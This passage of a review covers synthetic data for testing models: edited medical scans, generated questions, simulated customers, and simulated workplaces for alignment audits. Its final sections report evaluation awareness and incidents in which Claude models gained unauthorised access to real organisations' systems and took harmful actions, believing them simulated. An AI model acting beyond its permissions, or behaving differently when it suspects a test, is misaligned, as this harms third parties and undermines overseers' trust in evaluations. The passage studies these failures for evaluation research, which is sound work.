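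Pérez-García and colleagues used RadEdit for three stress tests. The first tested a COVID-19 classifier whose positive and negative training X-rays came from different hospitals, so it could classify them by recognising the hospital. They removed the signs of disease from the positive X-rays but left the hospital's markers. In the second, they removed the pneumothorax but kept the chest drain. In the third, they added fluid, pacemakers or consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) to X-rays of healthy lungs and checked whether a segmentation model could still outline the lungs.

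They ran each test on two models, one trained on narrow or biased data and the other on more suitable data. The first two rows of the table give accuracy, and the others give the Dice score, which measures the overlap between two outlines. All scores are out of 100.

| Test | Narrow training: real images | Narrow training: edited images | Better training: real images | Better training: edited images |
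|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 removed | 99.1 | 5.5 | 74.4 | 76.0 |
| Pneumothorax removed, drain kept | 93.3 | 17.9 | 93.7 | 81.7 |
| Fluid added | 97.4 | 93.8 | 95.5 | 93.9 |
| Pacemaker added | 97.4 | 85.0 | 95.5 | 87.3 |
| Consolidation added | 97.4 | 85.9 | 95.5 | 88.1 |

The second model is a control, because it should also have failed if the edits had left obvious signs of COVID-19 or badly damaged the X-rays. Its 76% accuracy suggests that most of the first classifier's errors came from relying on signs of the hospital instead of the disease.

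However, the two COVID-19 test sets aren't directly comparable, because the real set contained positive and negative cases, while every edited image was labeled "negative". A classifier that always answered "negative" would have scored 100% on the edited set. The similarity between 74.4 and 76.0 is therefore weaker evidence for the quality of the edits than it appears.

Testing the first classifier on real negative X-rays from the same source as the positive ones would be a more direct check. Pérez-García and colleagues had such X-rays and used them to train the better classifier, but their main results don't include the first classifier's score on them.

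For the pneumothorax test, the real test set had only 16 images with a drain and no pneumothorax, compared with 628 edited ones. Results on those 16 would still have been worth reporting separately. If the first model had been right on 3 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would have been 4% to 46%, which would have confirmed a severe weakness but not its exact size. Earlier studies had also found reliance on the data source and on chest drains, so the edited tests probably identified real weaknesses.

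The segmentation results are less clear. With pacemakers, the first model lost 12.4 points. The better-trained model, which was expected to handle them, still lost 8.2, about two thirds as much. Real pacemakers may be difficult for both models, or the edits may have made the scans harder in ways that real pacemakers would not.

RadEdit can't yet test every condition. For example, an enlarged heart would cover part of the lungs, making the original lung outlines incorrect. Pérez-García and colleagues also acknowledge that a drop in score may not reflect real-world performance if the edits are poor.

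### Comparing edited scans with real patient groups

*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) describes a different editor and compares its results with real patient data. The editor changes attributes such as the scanner type or the patient's recorded sex while largely preserving the anatomy. The researchers tested three model designs on chest X-rays and mammograms.

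The edited images predicted performance on real patients from a different population substantially better than traditional pixel changes did. They captured the direction and relative size of the change in performance, and they ranked models more accurately. RadEdit lacks this kind of evidence, and these results don't validate it. Scanner type and sex are also common enough to have real test groups, and the editor might do less well with a rare disease.

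### What image metrics miss in a brain scan

Most developers have no real patient data to compare their generated scans against, so they rely on metrics such as Fréchet inception distance (FID). In *Metrics that Matter*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested metrics that don't need a ground-truth version of each image. They damaged real brain scans in known ways and checked which metrics' scores changed.

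Two of the tests blurred the edges of tumours and altered the brightness pattern inside them. Blurred edges could cause errors in planning surgery or radiotherapy. Almost all the metrics, including FID, KID, precision and recall, stayed the same.

They also ran a segmentation model on each scan and estimated how good the model's outline was. Generated scans have no correct outline to compare with, so they trained a second network to predict the Dice score from a scan and an outline. To get training examples, they damaged outlines on real scans, where they could calculate the true score. The table gives the predicted Dice score, from 0 to 1, for unchanged scans and for the strongest version of each change.

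| Change | Before | After | FID and similar distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour edges blurred | 0.948 | 0.845 | Hardly changed |
| Tumour interiors altered | 0.948 | 0.881 | Hardly changed |
| Noise typical of MRI added | 0.907 | 0.451 | Got worse |
| Rarest type of artery layout removed | 0.907 | 0.901 | Improved |
| 45% of images replaced with training images | 0.907 | 0.909 | Improved |
| Implausible tissue contrast added | 0.907 | 0.908 | Got worse |

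The segmentation check detected the damaged tumours but not the artery layout missing from the set, because each remaining scan was still normal. The distances changed in the wrong direction when the layout was missing, so an engineer would have thought the set had improved. They also improved when the set contained copies of training images, which can make a test too easy if the system under test has learned from the same scans.

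The two approaches also ranked real generators differently. For scans of blood vessels, a GAN scored better than a variational autoencoder (VAE, an older type of generator) on several distance metrics, but its predicted Dice score was lower, at 0.67 compared with 0.86 for the VAE. Deo and colleagues recommend using both kinds of check and having experts look at the images.

A segmentation model may score poorly on a generated test scan because the generator drew the tumour badly or because the tumour has a vague edge, and a useful stress test should include scans of the second kind. A generator that erased tumours might score well, since the segmentation model could correctly find nothing.

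### Comparing a metric with two radiologists

Xing, Felder and colleagues (2023), in *You Don't Have to Be Perfect to Be Amazing*, tried to stop copies from counting as good synthetic images. For each real X-ray, they measured the distances to its nearest and fifth-nearest real neighbours. A synthetic image closer than the nearest neighbour counted as a copy, and one between the two distances as realistic but new. Their adjusted fidelity score is meant to be the share of synthetic images that are realistic but new in relation to at least one real image. (The printed formulas have 0 and 1 the wrong way round.)

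The adjustment doesn't remove every copy. Suppose the real images are at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and we use the second-nearest neighbour instead of the fifth. A synthetic image at 0.1 is almost a copy of the one at 0. But it is 2.9 away from the image at 3, whose real neighbours are 2 and 3 away, so it still counts as realistic but new.

Two radiologists, with one and two years of experience, rated 20 images from each set. Their ratings correlated significantly with the new score but not with FID, which also penalises a lack of variety. The comparison covers at most 15 image sets, and the ratings weren't independent because the radiologists could discuss them.

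Radiologists easily recognised all 20 images from one diffusion model as fake because of their texture, although the shape of the lungs was accurate. The images still helped train a network to recognise pneumonia in children. Xing and colleagues found no significant correlation between usefulness for training and any of the quality scores they used.

Judges with less medical knowledge may miss more flaws in generated scans. In *Simultaneous Dual-View Mammogram Synthesis Using Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2026), a non-expert checked 500 generated mammogram pairs, each meant to show two views of the same breast, and accepted 94% as consistent. Measurements of how well the two views matched still differed significantly from those for real pairs, though the average differences were small (0.020 and 0.016). Nobody checked whether a lesion visible in one view also appeared in the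 right place in the other.

Many studies of synthetic medical images don't use human readers. Of the 160 studies that Folguera-Profitós (2026) reviewed in *JMIR AI*, only 50 did, and 101 reported an automated measure of image quality, so at least 9 had neither. Folguera-Profitós rated only 60 of the studies as having a low overall risk of bias. The review's performance figures, such as a median gain of 1.2% in Dice score from adding synthetic images to real ones, come from using synthetic images for training, not testing.

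### Comparing shapes with topology

In November 2026, a group led by Virginia Tech published a different approach in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026), the approach combines statistics with computational topology, which describes shapes by features such as holes and separate pieces. The researchers compared synthetic mammograms with real patient data at different radiation doses. They want trials with synthetic data to reach the same conclusions as trials with real patients.

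The announcement doesn't give the formula, but persistent homology, a common technique in computational topology, illustrates the idea. A brightness threshold is lowered from white to black, and every pixel above it is marked. A small calcium deposit with a brightness of 0.9, surrounded by tissue at 0.4, appears as a separate spot at 0.9 and merges with the tissue at 0.4. Its persistence is the difference, 0.5. Random noise mostly produces spots that merge almost immediately, so their persistence is low. A statistical test can then compare the persistence values of real and synthetic scans.

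Such a comparison could detect a generator that regularly blurs small deposits, because their persistence would fall. But if it compares only whole sets, it could miss a single erased deposit. The announcement gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how large a fault must be for the method to detect it.

### The FDA's test sets and scorecards

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is exploring synthetic data as a way to shorten clinical trials. In its 2023 guidance on computer simulation, the agency asks manufacturers to state what question a simulation should answer and how much the decision depends on the simulation. The more the decision depends on it, and the more harm a wrong decision could cause, the stronger the evidence for the simulation should be. The guidance covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms, not stand-alone machine-learning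 models, so it has no specific rules for scans from a diffusion model.

FDA researchers have also built test data from explicit knowledge of anatomy. *T-SYNTH* (2025) describes synthetic breast images, both ordinary mammograms and three-dimensional scans, in which the researchers control the size and density of each lesion. In the published examples, lesions are 0% to 10% denser than the surrounding glandular tissue. An engineer could use such images to find the density at which a detector starts to miss lesions, without having to check whether a generator has erased them. The FDA lists the dataset in its catalogue of tools for assessing new devices (*T-SYNTH*, 2026).

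*A knowledge-based method for detecting network-induced shape artifacts in synthetic images* (Deshpande, Lago and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that finds anatomically unrealistic shapes in images from learned generators. A companion article on the same method, *Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts* (2025), reports FIDs of 22 and 43 for two sets of synthetic mammograms. Both scores are within the usual range for such images, but some of the images contained distorted breasts.

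Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fidelity*, combine several checks in a toolkit called ScoreCard. It reports how closely a synthetic set matches real scans, how much of their variety it covers, whether it breaks any constraints, whether patient information is complete and consistent across groups, and how well the developers have documented it. Legal compliance is left to the provider of the data. The constraint score is the share of scans that break at least one rule:

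CVR = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₖ I(sᵢ, cₖ)

I(sᵢ, cₖ) is 1 if scan sᵢ breaks rule cₖ and 0 otherwise. In the published example, the rules only check whether features such as brightness and colour stay within the range found in real images, not whether the anatomy is possible. They could therefore miss a cell with an impossible shape and flag a real image that is unusually bright.

In the example, 1% to 5% of the 160 synthetic images of tissue samples broke the rule for some individual features. Patient information was a bigger problem, with 44% of values missing for the synthetic images compared with 12% for the real ones. The scores probably overstate the similarity, because the generator used cell outlines from the same 16 real images that the synthetic ones were compared with.

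ScoreCard plotted the features of real and synthetic mammograms in two dimensions and measured how much the areas they covered overlapped. The overlap with real US mammograms was 0.76 for a generator trained on Swedish patients and 0.41 for one trained on Vietnamese patients. The generators also had different designs, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the patients. Comparing real Swedish and Vietnamese mammograms with the US ones would help separate the two causes.

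Kahaki and colleagues set no pass marks because an acceptable score depends on the type of scan and its purpose. They are still studying whether the scores relate to how well models perform. They note that their findings are not necessarily the FDA's official position.

Simulating scans with realistic physics doesn't guarantee variety. In one example, two sets of 1,000 simulated head scans, one with contrast agent and one without, each covered only a small part of the variation among real patients. All the scans came from one digital model of a head, with changes mainly to the arteries. A detector of bulging arteries could pass on every scan without being tested on the range of heads and scanners found in a hospital.

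## Synthetic users, questions and workplaces as tests of language models

Developers often test language models on text that other language models wrote. The input may be a single question, a conversation with a simulated customer, or a simulated workplace with files and tools. Engineers can't check such inputs for errors in perspective or anatomy, as they can with images, but they still have to state which properties of the target environment matter.

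Suppose an *agent*, a language model that acts through software tools, is being tested on handling returns for a shop. Real customers write "kettle broke", leave out the order number, mistype it when the agent asks, and keep demanding a refund after the agent refuses. Simulated customers should do these things about as often. The simulated shop must also be consistent. An order needs the same date in the database and in the confirmation email, and after a refund it should show as refunded. If the simulator loses the record of the refund, the agent may pay it twice. That failure would be a false alarm, because a real shop's database would have kept the record.

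### Questions from a generator and from students

Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tested a chatbot for students at Warsaw University of Technology. The chatbot searches a faculty's web pages and documents, and a language model writes an answer from the results. Google's NotebookLM generated 1,851 test questions from the documents, and 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently needed answered.

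The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' questions 6.8. Some students wrote a single word, such as "Timetable?". The students also asked about a narrower range of topics. Three sources covered 44% of their answerable questions, but only 15% of the generated ones.

The table gives the share of questions for which the right source was among the first five search results.

| Search method | Generated questions | Students' questions | Seconds per question |
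|---|---|---|---|
| By meaning (ChromaDB) | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
| By meaning (Qdrant) | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| By meaning and keywords (Qdrant) | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |

An engineer who tested only on the generated questions would pick the slowest method, but on the students' questions, the best and worst methods differed by 3 questions out of 165. Keyword matching helps with long questions but has little to match in a one-word question.

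Even the scores on real questions are weak evidence of how well the search works. Returning the same five popular pages to every student would also have scored 0.545 on those questions, compared with 0.233 on the generated ones.

The other 157 student questions (49%) had no single source, for example because they needed live data or were too vague. A generator that works from documents writes only questions that the documents answer, so its test never checks whether the chatbot will say it can't help. The students wrote their questions for a survey, though, and might type something different into a working chatbot.

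### Whether rankings survive

Generated questions worked better in a study of four other document collections. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) compared about 100 human-written questions per collection with 100 that GPT-4o wrote. They first varied how much text the search passed to the language model. The two sets of questions produced similar rankings of the settings, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.84 on the best measure of answer quality and 0.67 on two others.

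This is consistent with the Warsaw result. More text usually improved the answers to both kinds of question, so the settings were easy to rank. Keyword search, however, depends on the length of the question, and the Warsaw generator's questions were the wrong length.

When van Elburg and colleagues varied the language model that writes the answers, the rankings from synthetic and human questions often disagreed and were sometimes reversed. They suspect that GPT-4o's style favours some models, and that the human questions called for different kinds of answer from the synthetic ones. Chance also plays a large part, because each comparison includes only four or five systems.

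Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, ranked 13 models. Multiple-choice questions from a mixture of five generators gave almost the same order as human questions, with a Spearman correlation of 0.91, but the correlation for open-ended questions was only 0.61. Results from single generators varied widely, with multiple-choice correlations from 0.25 to 0.92. GPT-4.1 mini included so much detail in its questions that nearly every model scored close to 100%, which left little to distinguish them.

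A language model had also edited the "human" questions in that comparison. Originals such as "What day was the game played on?" make no sense without their source text, so Llama 4 Maverick rewrote most of them and supplied wrong answers to choose from. Llama 4 Maverick also generated the multiple-choice questions that agreed best with the human ones. Majurski and Matuszek report that using other models for the rewriting made little difference, but this shared step may still explain part of the high agreement.

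The researchers also read 120 generated questions and found 111 completely correct. If correct answers to the other nine were marked wrong, a perfect model would score 92.5%, so small differences between high scores on such a test mean little.

Synthetic questions can be correct but too easy. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had models write new versions of two reading tests, one about negation and one about quantities. The new questions often met the original guidelines, but they were easier for models than the human-written ones.

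### Tests that favour their author

A model that writes a test may do unusually well on it. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of several languages, and all three translated them. The researchers defined a model's bias as:

bias = (its average rank on its own test) − (its average rank on the other models' tests)

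First place is rank 1, so a negative value means the model does better on its own test. If Claude's average rank is 1.10 on its own test, and 1.60 and 1.70 on the other two, its bias is 1.10 − 1.65 = −0.55. The table gives the measured averages for translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo.

| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
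| Wrote the texts and judged the translations | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

In the first row, an independent program scored the translations. Most of Claude's bias therefore came from judging, while most of GPT's came from writing. When a model did both, it ranked itself first.

Xu and colleagues trace the writing bias to repetitive text. In Bemba and Aymara, 22% of Gemini's texts were highly repetitive, and each model performed better on its own repetitive texts than the other models did. Choosing more varied texts reduced the bias, though not equally for every model. The researchers chose languages in which the models are weak because all three score almost perfectly in common ones. The bias may therefore be smaller for an English-speaking shop.

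An engineer can often avoid this bias by leaving the model that wrote the test out of the comparison. *RankJudge* (2026) describes a test of how well models judge conversations, with one version written by GPT-5.5 and another by Claude Opus 4.7. The other models ranked almost the same on both versions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on each. If the model that wrote the test has to be included, removing one source of bias may not be enough, since *Silencer* (2025) reports several.

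### Simulated customers

τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, has a language model play the customer. The model receives instructions, such as which flight to book, and talks to the agent. A program then checks whether the final database is correct.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people and a range of language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most general-purpose models made the tasks easier for the agent than people did. Four models trained to imitate people made the tasks harder, apparently because these models followed their instructions badly.

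| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give their details all at once, so the agent didn't have to work out what was missing. When something went wrong, the simulated customers politely tried another way, while some real people complained.

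Zhou and colleagues score each behaviour by dividing twice the smaller of the real and simulated rates by their sum. For politeness, GPT-4o gets 2 × 15.3/(15.3 + 49.0), or 48%. The score compares only averages, so a simulator whose customers were each polite in 15.3% of their messages would get 100%, even if some real customers were always polite and the rest never were.

A simulator can behave unlike people and still predict how often the agent succeeds. To measure this, the researchers grouped tasks by difficulty and calculated a *calibration error*:

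calibration error = Σ wᵢ · |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with human and simulated customers at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of tasks at that level. GPT-4o had a calibration error of 0.096, not much more than the 0.081 between different groups of people. GPT-5.1 had a better overall score for resembling people but a larger calibration error, 0.172. The calibration error is therefore more useful than the overall score to an engineer who only needs the success rate.

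Asking a simulator to act more like a person may backfire. In a small trial, a prompt based on the study's findings made some of GPT-5 mini's behaviour more human, but its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

The study also casts doubt on how τ-bench counts success. People said that 71% of the conversations the program marked as failed were successful, and that 33% of those it marked as passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some disagreement is expected, since a customer can leave satisfied without knowing that the database is wrong. The participants were also only playing customers, and someone who has really lost a flight might be less patient.

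### Differences between groups of users

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it had completed in all five, so the average simulated success rate was 50%.

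The agent's success rate with American participants was 45.2%. This was close to its overall rate with simulated customers, but the gap at each difficulty level averaged 15.1 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded in 31% of conversations with the participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded in 39%.

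Part of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably due to how the researchers chose them. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of five failures in a row, so some of the "0%" tasks got that score by chance. Zhou and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using the average over all their simulators to define difficulty.

| American participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
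|---|---|---|
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

The simulated average of 50% fits the first group but is more than 10 points too high for the second. The difference between the groups remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. The difference was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 19 points, although the second group had only 22 participants of that age. Differences between countries were smaller and not significant.

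The failures also had different causes. Among 45 failed conversations of each kind, the researchers blamed the agent alone for 49% of those with simulated customers and 24% of those with people. Most failures with people began with the customer, for example through a misunderstanding. A developer who studied only simulated failures might improve how the agent carries out requests when it needs to get better at clarifying them.

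The choice of simulator also affects an agent's score, by enough that an engineer could mistake the difference for an improvement in the agent. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated customers for a broad comparison of agents, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people. The engineer could combine the two sets of results with the difference estimator, provided the people resemble the agent's future customers.

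### Workplaces that look artificial

Companies also use simulated workplaces to check whether a model would do something harmful, such as deleting files without permission. In Anthropic's tool Petri, an *auditor* model plays the user and invents every tool's output, the tested model does the work, and a judge model scores the transcript. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) warns that an auditor that has to invent everything can produce contrived or inconsistent scenes. The tested model may then notice that it is being tested and behave differently.

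*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes an attempt to make these scenes more convincing by having a model criticise and revise each of the auditor's messages before sending it. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the tested model, the audits won 26% of realism comparisons, up from 10%, and Sonnet voiced suspicion less often.

The revised audits also revealed less concerning behaviour than a baseline with the same computing budget. But the baseline ran several versions of a scene and kept the one with the most concerning behaviour, so it would have revealed more even if realism had no effect. Revision might also have weakened the temptation to misbehave. The difference therefore doesn't show that contrived scenes had been causing false alarms. A cleaner experiment would keep the tempting request word for word and change only its surroundings.

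Some of a model's suspicion that it is being tested comes from the task, and some comes from the simulated workplace. The UK AI Security Institute separates the two causes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), using real coding sessions by its own staff for comparison. If a model suspects a test even when its task is routine coding, the simulated workplace is the likely cause. But many tests involve high-stakes decisions that nobody yet gives to such a model, and more realistic details, such as better file names, won't make those decisions seem routine.

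### Suspicion and behaviour

Researchers can ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test, but a correct answer doesn't show that the model recognized the test while working. They can also search its written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test, but this is error-prone because, for example, a programming agent often writes "test" for unrelated reasons. The automated search in *Propensity Inference* (2026) looked for words such as "scenario", "test" and "simulation". When the researchers read the results, every case from a model outside the Claude family was false or ambiguous.

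To find out whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour, researchers have to add or remove that suspicion and compare the results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) review such experiments, and the findings conflict. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that suspicion had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Aranguri and Bloom found that voiced suspicion made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. Schoen and colleagues found that suspicion changed how often models acted covertly. OpenAI states that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

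A model can also change its behaviour without voicing suspicion. In another experiment that both reviews describe, further training on documents about how evaluations work made models score as safer, even though the models never mentioned a test. The absence of suspicion in a transcript is therefore weak evidence that a test was convincing. Nor does a model's voiced suspicion prove that it would have acted differently in a real workplace.

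### Tests from real usage

Developers can build tests from real conversations instead of inventing scenarios. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, takes conversations with an earlier model and has the new model write the replies. The aim is to predict how often the new model will misbehave after release.

In 8 of 11 cases where the rate of a kind of misbehaviour later changed by at least half, the method beat the assumption that nothing would change. It beat estimates from deliberately difficult prompts in 4 of 4 cases. This evidence is promising but thin, because a method only as good as assuming no change would still win at least 8 of 11 comparisons about 11% of the time.

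Models suspected a test about as often in these replayed conversations as in real use, which was not true of traditional evaluations. OpenAI adds that developers can look for rarer misbehaviour by replaying more conversations. However, old conversations can't show how people will use a new model's abilities. Agents are also harder to test this way, because each new action needs a simulated response from the files and tools.

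Outside evaluators usually can't see a company's conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers public ones as a substitute. The continuation audits mentioned earlier similarly use public coding sessions, but an auditor model continues each session for several turns, so the history is real and only the later part is artificial.

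### Real systems that a model takes for a test

A model can also mistake a real environment for a test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models' instructions described an exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

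Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered three of the incidents. It treated them as closer to operational failures because the models repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. Anthropic now considers that reasoning biased and regrets using it to make such strong claims about what the models believed.

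The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the tool outputs from the incident one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for only 1%. These figures aren't directly comparable because only the copies were asked directly. A more informative figure is the 72% of outputs that the model had described as part of the simulation.

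Anthropic then replayed a moment just before a harmful step, with added signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took the harmful step stayed at about 45%. An unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from taking that step, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

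Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. The table shows how often it continued when Anthropic replayed the incident with additional information.

| Added information | Share of replays with action against the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
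| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| An instruction prohibiting access | 0% |

Permission mattered far more than realism for this model. A simulated workplace with perfectly realistic files could still give misleading results when it made clear what the agent may do but the real workplace did not.

Anthropic later built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had expressed a belief that at least part of the situation was fake. Because that belief was correct, these failures may not reflect how the models would act in a real situation, but Mythos 5 had previously acted on the same belief when it was wrong. The percentages also don't predict how often the models would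 take such actions in real use. The auditor adapted its messages to provoke harmful behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often such impossible tasks occur in practice.

Anthropic suspects that training its models mostly in simulated environments makes them too ready to assume they are in one. Before the incidents, it had never tested them on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It now includes such exercises in its testing before release.
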